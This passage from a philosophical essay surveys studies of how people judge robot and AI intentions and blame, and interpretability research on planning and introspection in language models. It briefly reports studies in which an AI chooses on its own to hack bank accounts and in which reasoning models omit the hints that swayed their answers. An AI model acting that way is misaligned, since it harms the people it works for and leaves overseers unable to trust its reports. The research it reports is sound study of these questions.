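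But the description may not have changed many people's minds about whether the robots were conscious. Although the students had read an explicit statement of whether they were, ratings of whether the robots experienced things like the smell of food rose by only 0.91 points. If most students kept their own opinion of robots, we would expect small effects on everything else.

In their other study, Nahmias and colleagues did not tell people whether the robots were conscious. They analysed answers from 324 students, who read about either robots or human beings doing the same things, such as standing in a shop for a minute holding two boxes of cereal and then putting one back. Students rated the robots lower than the human beings for free will, emotion and reasoning. Students who thought the robots were conscious rated them higher on all three, but that may only be because some people rate robots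 more generously in general.

Neither study found that it mattered whether the robots had learned from experience or engineers had programmed all their knowledge in advance. Berkich thought Baker had overlooked the importance of learning machines. If these students are typical, learning does not make a machine seem much more like an agent to most people, or at least a few sentences about it do not.

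Nahmias and colleagues also asked why people connect consciousness with free will. Students who read that the robots were conscious gave them higher ratings for basic emotions such as fear and for social emotions such as guilt and pride. Both kinds of emotion rating predicted ratings of free will, but ratings of sensations did not. After statistical adjustment for the emotion ratings, describing the robots as conscious made a difference of only 0.003 points to ratings of free will, down from 0.31. This fits the researchers' proposal that a free agent must care about what happens, and that nothing can matter to something that feels nothing. But the students gave all these ratings in the same survey, so their opinions about free will could have influenced their ratings of emotion.

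Caring seems more important for freedom than for acting on purpose. Someone too depressed to care whether she eats can still pick up a fork on purpose. This suggests that a theory built on caring would not explain why an act must be conscious to be intentional. She is conscious, though, so the example does not show that a robot could also act on purpose without caring.

### The capacity to choose

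Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle found that people's judgements depend mainly on whether an agent can choose. As Brown University (2014) describes their work, 197 people each read about one of five agents: an ordinary man, a man whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot. They rated how much blame the agent deserved for seven misdeeds, then said what capacities it had.

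People blamed the ordinary man and the cyborg most, and the robot and the man without self-control least. They generally said the cyborg had free will but no soul, and the man without self-control had a soul but no free will. The best predictors of how much free will and blame people attributed to an agent were whether they thought it could choose intentionally and whether they thought it was free from others' control.

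A second experiment with 124 people gave similar results, although 68% of them believed in souls. The psychology magazine In-Mind gives figures that appear to come from this experiment. The perceived capacity for choice accounted for 41% of the variation in judgements of free will and 52% of the variation in blame, while having a soul or being an uncaused cause accounted for 7% and none. *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* reports that attempts to shake people's general belief in free will did not change how much they blamed others, whereas changing a particular agent's apparent ability to choose had a strong effect.

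These findings may be consistent with Shepherd's, even though they seem to show that people care about choice and not about consciousness. Monroe and his colleagues compared souls with choice, and did not separately vary whether the agents were conscious. The cyborg that people credited with choice had a human brain, so they may well have assumed that it was conscious. The unconscious Sal is the case that would separate choice from consciousness, and most people denied that he decided anything. Perhaps people require only a capacity for choice, but doubt that anything unconscious has it.

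The connection between consciousness and choice also works in the other direction. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, asked people about a humanoid machine without saying whether it was conscious. In one version its mechanisms were deterministic, so that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour. In the other version the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. In the largest of their three studies, 152 people read one of these versions and rated several statements from 1 to 7:

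| Statement about the machines | Deterministic | Indeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| They are probably conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 |
| They have free will | 1.96 | 3.38 |
| They deliberate and make choices | 2.33 | 4.06 |
| What they want and believe explains what they do | 2.54 | 3.66 |

Determinism therefore made the machines seem less conscious and less like creatures with beliefs and desires. The effect on consciousness was larger in the first study, where the averages were 2.54 and 4.17. In the story of Mr Y, his friends learn about his algorithms when they learn that he feels nothing, but Björnsson and Shepherd show that a description of the mechanism alone can affect how people judge a machine's mind. The effect depends on what the description emphasises, since saying that scientists could predict and control the machine did not clearly change how conscious people thought it was.

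People seem to think that consciousness, choice, beliefs and desires go together, so if they think a machine lacks one, they tend to think it lacks the others too. This makes it difficult to tell whether consciousness is part of what people mean by acting intentionally or only something they expect in anything that acts intentionally.

### Unconscious acts and unconscious agents

The driver who takes her exit in mid-conversation, the teacher at the window and Jim with Larry on his blind side are all conscious but unaware of something at the time, whereas the unconscious Sal is never aware of anything. Nahmias and colleagues point out that philosophers who discuss responsibility often consider only cases like the driver's. Some of these philosophers would blame a man who forgets to help a friend move house because he doesn't care enough, even though he never consciously decided to stay away.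 It is unclear whether they would say the same of a creature that had never been conscious.

People seem to attribute more free will to a conscious agent who is unaware of an act than to an agent that is never conscious. Jim's punch on his blind side got an average rating of about 4.2 for free will, and the unconscious Sal got 2.97. These ratings come from different stories and different groups of people, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much this difference matters. A better experiment would use one story to compare a conscious machine that doesn't notice what it is doing with a machine that is never conscious.

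If the difference is real, it weakens the parity argument as a claim about the everyday concept. People are only somewhat willing to call an act intentional when a conscious agent does it without awareness, which gives some support to the argument's second step, that acts with unconscious causes can be intentional. But someone could accept every step because of cases like the driver's and still exclude the delivery robot because it isn't conscious at all. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the concept does not require a conscious agent, and examples about people cannot show this.

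It is uncertain how much consciousness matters to people's judgments about intentional action, as opposed to free action. Shepherd's participants mostly denied that an unconscious machine decides, while the students in the robot study did not clearly distinguish between conscious and unconscious robots when they rated planning and acting for reasons. Neither group was asked whether an unconscious machine did something on purpose. A researcher could ask people whether the theatre's agent hired the van on purpose, after explaining how its file guides what it does. If they still said no, they would probably be treating consciousness as a requirement. If they changed their minds, they had perhaps only assumed that nothing unconscious could make and keep a plan.

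The researcher would also have to find out what people mean by "conscious". Shepherd's description of Sal includes both phenomenal consciousness, such as feeling pain, and deliberation, which may be closer to access consciousness. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery argue that non-philosophers do not think of their mental lives in terms of phenomenal consciousness, but Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan dispute this. If Sytsma and Machery are right, people who say that a free agent must be conscious may be asking for something that an engineer could build into a robot.

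### Whether theories should follow ordinary judgements

Shepherd gives two reasons for philosophers to take these judgements seriously. Philosophers often defend their theories by appealing to intuitions that most people are supposed to share, and a theory of free will that ignores what people mean by the term may be about something else. He does not think ordinary opinion decides the matter, since a philosopher can depart from it with good reason. Mele and colleagues similarly hold that anyone analysing an ordinary concept has to account for evidence about how people use it, but they allow that philosophers may study other concepts.

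An 1818 legal dispute shows the difference between asking how people use a word and asking about the thing it names. A New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was "fish oil" under an inspection law. Although a naturalist testified that whales are not fish, the jury decided that, for the purposes of the law, they were. The jurors may well have been right about how most people in New York used the word "fish", but their verdict was not evidence about the anatomy of whales.

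Brożek and Jakubiec make a claim about folk psychology, so surveys like Shepherd's are the right kind of evidence for or against it. A functionalist does not need the public to agree when she claims that the theatre's agent contains a state that commits it to hiring a van. But people's judgements are relevant if she adds that the agent hired the van intentionally, in the everyday sense of the word. Nahmias and colleagues think that anyone who denies that consciousness is essential to free will should explain why most people believe it is and why they are wrong. It seems fair to ask the same of someone who denies that consciousness is essential to intentional action.

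She could answer that people have never had to separate agency from consciousness. Until recently, everything they met that seemed to run its own life also seemed conscious. They may therefore expect agents to be conscious, just as someone who has seen only white swans expects swans to be white. Björnsson and Shepherd discuss a similar possibility, that the connection is an accident of human thinking that an ideal reasoner would set aside. They also mention the opposite, that the connection reveals something about the nature of agency. Their results are compatible with both possibilities, and asking more people the same questions would not help decide between them.

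## How people describe what real machines do

People sometimes describe things as acting on purpose even when they plainly have no minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around near a box with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and many saw a fight between the triangles.

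The students need not have believed that a triangle can be angry. Brożek and Jakubiec, who predict that people will not accept a machine as the author of its acts, say that nobody keeps interpreting shapes this way for long. They are probably right about the belief, if anyone ever held it, but the impression may last longer. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them, and the film may still look like a fight to viewers who know that shapes have no feelings.

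There is also evidence that children outgrow such ideas about robots. In a 2006 study of how young children think about robotic pets, Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz found that older children were less inclined to treat the robots as living things and seemed to revise their ideas piece by piece. But a child who has learned that a robot dog isn't alive and needs no food may still think it fetched the ball on purpose. To find out whether people outgrow that idea too, researchers have to ask adults.

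### The same act by a person and a robot

In 2017 Thellman and colleagues gave 90 university students in Sweden pictures and short descriptions of eight events in a kitchen, in which a character called Ellis did things such as mop the floor, lie about having cooked the dinner, make a fantastic cake, burn a cake or break a glass. Ellis was a human for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional Ellis's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings averaged 4.14 for the human and 4.16 for the robot.

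This near-tie hides two differences that cancel out. Students rated the pleasant events as more intentional when Ellis was human (5.40, against 5.00 for the robot). The overall averages then imply that they rated the unpleasant events as more intentional when Ellis was a robot, at about 3.3 against 2.9. (The paper's results section reports the opposite for three of the four unpleasant events, but its discussion agrees with the arithmetic.)

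Thellman and colleagues suggest that people expect more malice from robots. Alternatively, the students may have been less sure what counts as an accident when a machine is involved. They rated a conscious goal 1.4 as an explanation of why the human burned the cake and 2.3 for the robot, while for the fantastic cake the ratings were 6.4 and 5.8. In both cases the robot's rating is closer to the middle of the scale. If the second explanation is right, the students distinguished less sharply between deliberate and accidental behaviour for the robot, and the matching averages do not show that they saw the robot and the human in the same way.

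They also thought the robot had less control over its behaviour (4.08, against 4.61 for the human), and the difference was largest for lying. Yet they thought a goal explained the robot's lie almost as well as the human's. Both results would make sense if they pictured a machine pursuing a goal that somebody else had given it. Participants in Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), however, were as willing to ascribe an intention to deceive to a robot as to a human. They were also as willing to call what the robot said a lie and to blame the robot.

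### Choosing between a mind and a mechanism

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked 106 Italian speakers to choose between a mental and a mechanical explanation for 34 scenes, a choice the students in the kitchen study did not have to make. Each scene showed a humanoid robot called iCub in three photographs, for example pointing at an object or grasping it. Below the photographs, a slider ran between two sentences. One explained the behaviour by a mental state such as curiosity, and the other by something mechanical such as calibration, so the slider in effect set Dennett's intentional stance against his design stance.

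On a scale from 0 (mechanical) to 100 (mental), the average answer was 40.73. Marchesi and colleagues point out that this is well above 0, but an average above 0 is easy to get, because no answer can be below 0 and even careless answers raise it.

The variation between scenes is more informative. Average scores ranged from 10.07 for the scene with the most mechanical answers to 78.16 for the one with the most mental answers, although every scene showed the same robot. iCub's actions probably explain some of this difference, but the wording of the sentences may also contribute. Fourteen philosophy graduates rated the first drafts without knowing that they described a robot, and found many of the "mechanical" sentences neither clearly mechanical nor clearly mental. The researchers rewrote 15 pairs, but a scene's score may still depend on which of its two sentences sounds more natural.

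People usually moved the slider well away from the middle. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 had averages on the mechanical side and 27 on the mental side. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a later version of the test to measure such differences between people.

However, both kinds of explanation can be true at once. The driver took her exit because she wanted to get home, and also because her muscles contracted. Someone who chooses the calibration explanation for iCub may only think it is the more useful one to mention. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found the task very strange. So a mechanical description seems out of place for a person, but both kinds seem natural enough for a robot that participants can choose between them.

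### Who gets the blame

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the weather made it serious or trivial.

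Whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company, people ascribed knowledge to Jarvis to about the same degree and generally denied that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. Blame depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew and only slightly on what Jarvis was. People blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company.

This is weaker evidence about the robot's mind than it may seem. The story states that Jarvis knows about the pollution, so people who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. The pollution is also a side effect, like the harm that Knobe's chairman caused, so the answers reveal little about what people thought the robot was trying to do.

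Oddly, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made many people ill than when rain diluted it and nobody suffered. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after real harm people look for a human who is "really" responsible. On that explanation, people will treat a robot as responsible for its act as long as the act does little harm. The effect was small, though, and Stuart and Kneer do not settle on an explanation.

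Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In the first, a user tells the system to make money, and the system chooses on its own to hack. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In the second, some participants read that the user had told the system to hack, and they gave the AI an average of 47 and the user 87.

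Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human being did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare the blame that a human being and an AI received for the same act:

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because the other said to | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other to make money, without saying how | 50 | 26 |
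| Was told only to make money, and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

The AI scored 20 to 40 points lower than the human in every row. But people did not treat it like a faulty tool, since they blamed it 27 points more when it had chosen the crime than when it had followed an order. For the human hacker, the difference was only 7 points. People apparently assume that a human could have refused the order, and they are less sure that an AI could.

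In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. When the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped the safety tests, people rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the loss. Including the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. This is some evidence against the idea that people blame a machine only until they find a human to blame.

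The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame averaged 70 for the model and 79 for the tool. On Bratman's account of intention, the intention would belong to the part that made the plan. The extra blame for the tool therefore suggests that people judged partly by how close each part was to the harm, not just by which part intended it.

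Carro and Lagnado did not ask whether the AI acted intentionally, and blame is an imperfect guide to that, as the answers about violent Jim's uncontrolled punch showed. But they did ask to what extent each agent could foresee the outcome. When the AI had chosen the method, the average rating was 69 for the AI and 42 for the user, so participants seem to have credited the AI with something like a belief about what would happen.

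Studies in other settings have found different results. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study by Brailsford and colleagues in which people held AI systems more responsible than their human partners in everyday tasks. Another 2025 study, by Qiao and colleagues, found that people judged the two similarly in healthcare.

### How a short video changes the answers

In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether a few minutes of video could change people's views about what language models can do. Such a short video should have little effect if those views are settled. The participants were 470 American adults who knew little about AI. Some watched a video of under five minutes that explained how language models predict the next word. Others watched one about using the models as tools, or one that presented them as companions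 and compared talking to them with talking to a close friend. A fourth group watched nothing. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how capable language models are of 40 things, including reasoning, feeling tired and having intentions.

Ratings averaged 2.89 without a video and 3.37 after the companion video. The increase extended to ratings for having intentions, which the video did not discuss. Some participants may have guessed what answers the researchers expected, but it is still striking that a video was enough to shift their ratings. If people's views are this easy to change, companies that advertise chatbots as friends may be changing them too.

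The video about how the algorithm predicts words had no clear effect on participants' ratings (the average was 2.80). Brożek and Jakubiec, by contrast, expect Mr Y's friends to stop seeing him as an agent once they learn about his algorithms. The comparison is not exact, because these participants already knew they were rating software, and most of their ratings were low to begin with.

Participants may also have distinguished between pursuing a goal and intending something. Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities following earlier research. The group that includes making choices and working toward a goal averaged 4.58 without a video. The group that includes having intentions averaged 1.63, but it also includes getting hungry and feeling tired, which few people would attribute to a language model. Having intentions scored higher than either of those, so the gap between the two averages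 is a misleading measure of how far participants separated goals from intentions.

### Whether people mean it literally

Someone who says that a robot knew about the pollution may mean only that it had the information. To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed people four statements together: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the statement with quotation marks or the one about having information. Their preference for these two statements was no stronger for the robot than for the employee.

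This doesn't prove that they meant it literally, because Jarvis is a character in a story. Viewers of the Donald Duck cartoon would also say without quotation marks that Donald knows things, since they are answering within the story.

In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked more directly, using a distinction their co-author Edoardo Datteri drew between stances people can take towards a robot's mind. A realist believes that the robot has the mental states people ascribe to it, an anti-realist believes that it has none of them, and an agnostic has no settled view. Datteri also defines attributing a mental state to a robot as believing that the robot has it, so an anti-realist who says that the delivery robot wants to get past a pram is not attributing a desire to it.

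In this pilot study, 66 people in Sweden chose the statement that best matched their view, for today's robots and then for robots in principle, including future ones:

| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have (or can have) thoughts and intentions | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| They lack (or cannot have) thoughts and intentions | 71.2% | 51.5% |

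People who denied that today's robots have thoughts and intentions mostly said this was because robots are programmed or lack a biological basis or consciousness. This fits Shepherd's finding that people mostly denied free will to a humanlike machine when it was not conscious in the story.

Thellman and colleagues also asked whether people believed what they said or merely accepted it, as a barrister may accept her client's story during a trial. People can revise what they accept more easily than what they believe, so the participants considered 15 claims, such as that thinking requires a nervous system, and then answered the question about robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer. This may be a sign of real belief, but the exercise was short, and people may simply have repeated the answer they had given a few minutes earlier.

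The percentages are rough. The researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach, about half of them students, and the 4.5% represents three people. Even with a random sample of this size, the 71.2% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

In the English translation, the anti-realist statement about today's robots is that they lack "genuine" thoughts and intentions, but the word "genuine" does not appear in the statement about robots in principle. Someone who thinks that robots have intentions of a limited kind could agree with the first and reject the second, which may account for part of the difference between the two columns. Each statement also combines thoughts with intentions, so a person who believed that robots have intentions but no thoughts had no suitable answer.

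### Machines as authors of their acts

Brożek and Jakubiec compared Mr Y to a falling stone. The blame studies count against this comparison, because participants gave the AI 74 points out of 100 and thought it foresaw the damage better than its user did. Nobody would judge a stone that way. The participants knew from the start that they were reading about a machine. They treated the AI as less of an author than a human who did the same thing, but as more of an author than a user who had only asked for money.

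The prediction is better supported as a claim about what people say they believe when asked directly. Few participants in the Swedish pilot said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. But Brożek and Jakubiec cannot rely on this too heavily, because they hold that everyday practice matters more than whether intentions are real, and people already explain and judge what machines do in some of the terms they use for one another.

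Brożek and Jakubiec could reply that moving a slider in an online survey is not the practice they meant. Participants can easily give an imaginary AI 74 points for blame without resenting it or feeling that justice has been done when a court rules against it, and none of these experiments measured those feelings. Researchers could learn more from people who have worked with an AI agent for months and then lost money through something it did. Some of them might be angry with the agent itself, while others might complain to the developer or just change the settings.

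## What in current AI systems could play the part of an intention

The theatre's agent keeps its plan in a file that people can read and change. But most of what a language model computes never appears in a file or in the text the model produces. As the model processes each word, its layers calculate long lists of numbers called activations, and the next word depends on them. Researchers can now interpret some of these numbers and change them while the model is running, so they can look there for a state that works like an intention.

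### Four tests

A state inside a machine could reasonably be called an intention if it passed four tests. Each test concerns one or two of the five components in Malle and Knobe's model of acting intentionally.

| Test | What has to be true of the state | Component it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | It represents something that the act would bring about | Desire and belief |
| Control | Changing it changes the act to match | Intention |
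| Persistence | It lasts until the act is done, and the system finds other means when something gets in the way | Intention and skill |
| Report | The system can say what it is aiming at, and what it says depends on this state | Awareness |

Passing the outcome test alone is weak evidence of an intention. A weather forecast represents rain without aiming at it, and a representation of a piano on a stage might also be only a prediction. The control test rules out states that only accompany an act. Persistence distinguishes a settled plan from a passing tendency. It is also evidence of skill, because luck like the darts novice's probably doesn't explain a system reaching the same result by several routes.

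The report test may be too strict, because the awareness component requires only that an agent know what it is doing, and dogs dig for bones without being able to report it. A report is also evidence of access consciousness at most, so passing all four tests would not satisfy someone who accepts Searle's connection principle.

### Intended effects and side effects

If someone does something for the sake of a result, she usually loses her reason for doing it once the result is certain anyway. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and if they were bound to grow she wouldn't bother. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this idea into a formal definition of the intention with which an agent acts. In simplified form, an agent that chose act a intended outcome o if there was another act a′ for which

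U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

Here U is how well the agent expects things to turn out. The agent intended the outcome o if guaranteeing o would have made some other act at least as good as the one it chose. The outcome can also be a set of outcomes, but the set must contain nothing superfluous, which excludes effects that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross the park or keep to the street. The park is hilly, so the robot loses 2 points for battery use if it goes that way and 1 if it takes the street. If it crosses the park, the parcel arrives on time and the ducks on the path scatter. If it keeps to the street, the parcel is late and the ducks stay where they are. In one version, the robot gets 10 points for delivering on time and none for scattering the ducks. In the other, the park keeper wants the path clear, so the robot gets 10 points for scattering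 the ducks and none for delivering on time.

| What earns 10 points | Park | Street | Street, if the parcel were sure to be on time | Street, if the ducks were sure to scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A punctual parcel | 8 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Scattered ducks | 8 | −1 | −1 | 9 |

The robot's behavior looks the same in both versions. It crosses the park because that route scores 8 and the street scores −1. Suppose it earns points for punctuality. If the parcel were guaranteed to arrive on time by either route, the street would be better (9 against 8), so the robot intends the parcel to be on time. If the ducks were guaranteed to scatter, the street would still score −1, so scattering them is a side effect, even if the robot predicted exactly where they would fly. When the robot instead earns points for scattering the ducks, it intends to scatter them, and punctuality is the side effect.

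Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason for a choice. If punctuality and scattered ducks earned 6 points each, the park would be worth 10. Guaranteeing one of them on the street would raise the street's value to only 5, but guaranteeing both would raise it to 11, so the robot would intend the two together.

On this definition, Knobe's chairman did not intend to harm the environment, although most people said he harmed it intentionally. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action, so their definition doesn't settle whether the robot scatters the ducks on purpose in the everyday sense.

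The definition depends on what the agent expects, which researchers can seldom read from a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

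They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. In the original training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters placed it directly in front of the trained system, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had apparently not been running there for the coin. A second system, trained with coins in many places, did change its behaviour when the coin was moved. Both systems had been rewarded for collecting coins, but only the second intended to collect them.

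A thermostat would pass this test too, since it leaves the heating off if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, but they consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple. In another case, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, in which case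 it had not intended to teach him. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence only made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach him. The two replies don't show which explanation is right.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Looking inside a model can sometimes answer questions that its replies don't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, which also published the research. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one word at a time, it might have started the second line without a plan for how the line would end.

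To find out, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these affected one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

When they then suppressed "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote towards "habit" instead. When they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the next line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line changed too. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night. With "green" added, it wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" added, about a path lit for a lone white rabbit.

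The state at the line break therefore represents an outcome and controls the act. It is less clear whether the state passes the persistence test. The model can use what it computed at the line break while it writes later words, much as the theatre's agent consults its file. But "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which seems more like considering two options than having settled on one. A better test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

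The method also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say that tracing features gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are cases where it worked.

Results for other companies' models are more mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of various sizes from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on them. The other models passed the outcome test but failed the control test.

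*What's the plan?* reports that researchers could change the rhyme in a range of models by adjusting the activations. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's result, because altering an internal state may change what a model writes even if the model doesn't normally rely on that state. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard: a model plans only if the same state leads to both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, for example when a state for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, models often pick the rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

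### Concepts that a model is ready to mention

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general kind of state than those involved in rhyming, again in Anthropic's models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. When the pattern for "spider" is strong, the model is more likely to mention spiders, though it may never do so.

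When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model before it answered, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also found a planned rhyme. When they replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the end of a line changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

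One experiment comes closer to a decision. The model was given a record of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told that the last choice had made it either happy or sad. It then had to choose again. After "happy", the patterns for words like "repeat" were strong, and after "sad", those for words like "switch". Swapping these patterns reversed the choice in both directions, so a state that represented a strategy controlled what the model did. But the choice followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show that the strategy would have lasted.

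Another experiment is more relevant to persistence, because an intention to act later has to last while the agent does something else. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was halfway through the word "crookedly", the pattern for "orange" was among the strongest. The model can evidently keep something available during an unrelated task, at least for a sentence.

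Some tasks did not depend on these patterns. When the experimenters gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the difference between what people can report and what they do automatically. The driver who takes her exit in mid-conversation similarly uses information that she isn't reporting or thinking about. The comparison is limited, though, because the language of a passage is a fact the model uses, not a goal.

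These patterns have several of the defining features of access consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Outside checks are limited so far. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. The two, Dehaene and Naccache, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and that the research changed partly in response. This probably improved the work, but it isn't an independent replication. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example with an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

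### What models report about themselves

A report is good evidence of an intention only if it depends on the state it describes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's report of how it had added two numbers apparently did not depend on how it had added them. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95 by combining two results. Some of its features gave an estimate near 92, and others gave the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data.

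This mistake matters less for intentions than it may seem, since people also act on purpose without knowing how their brains guide their movements. The model's account of its method was wrong, but it correctly identified what the model was trying to work out.

A more serious problem arises if a model conceals or overlooks what made it choose an answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows that even reasoning written before a decision can leave out something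 that decided it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reports can depend on its internal states, again using Anthropic's own models. He recorded the activations associated with a word such as "dust", added them to the model's activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but mentioned a calm ocean in the same answer.

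In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called the reply an accident. If he had added the activations for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word, and it invented a reason. Adding them only after the forced reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a state that existed before the reply, as the report test requires. But its claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

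Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with large open models. These models could tell that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably say what, and they often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". This matters for the report test, because an agent that knew it had an intention, but not what the intention was, could hardly report it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant its developers trained it to be. Lindsey co-wrote that paper, so it does not independently confirm his results.

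### False explanations in people and machines

The experiment with "bread" resembles Wegner and Wheatley's study of forced cursor stops. In both, a matching idea shortly before the event made the event seem intended. Models that leave a hint out of their explanations also resemble the shoppers who said they chose stockings for the knit, and the people who justified choosing a face they had rejected.

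A person can act intentionally and still explain the action wrongly. The shoppers meant to pick the best pair, even though they were wrong about the reasons for their choice. Anyone who argues that models have no intentions because they misdescribe the causes of their answers would have to draw the same conclusion about people.

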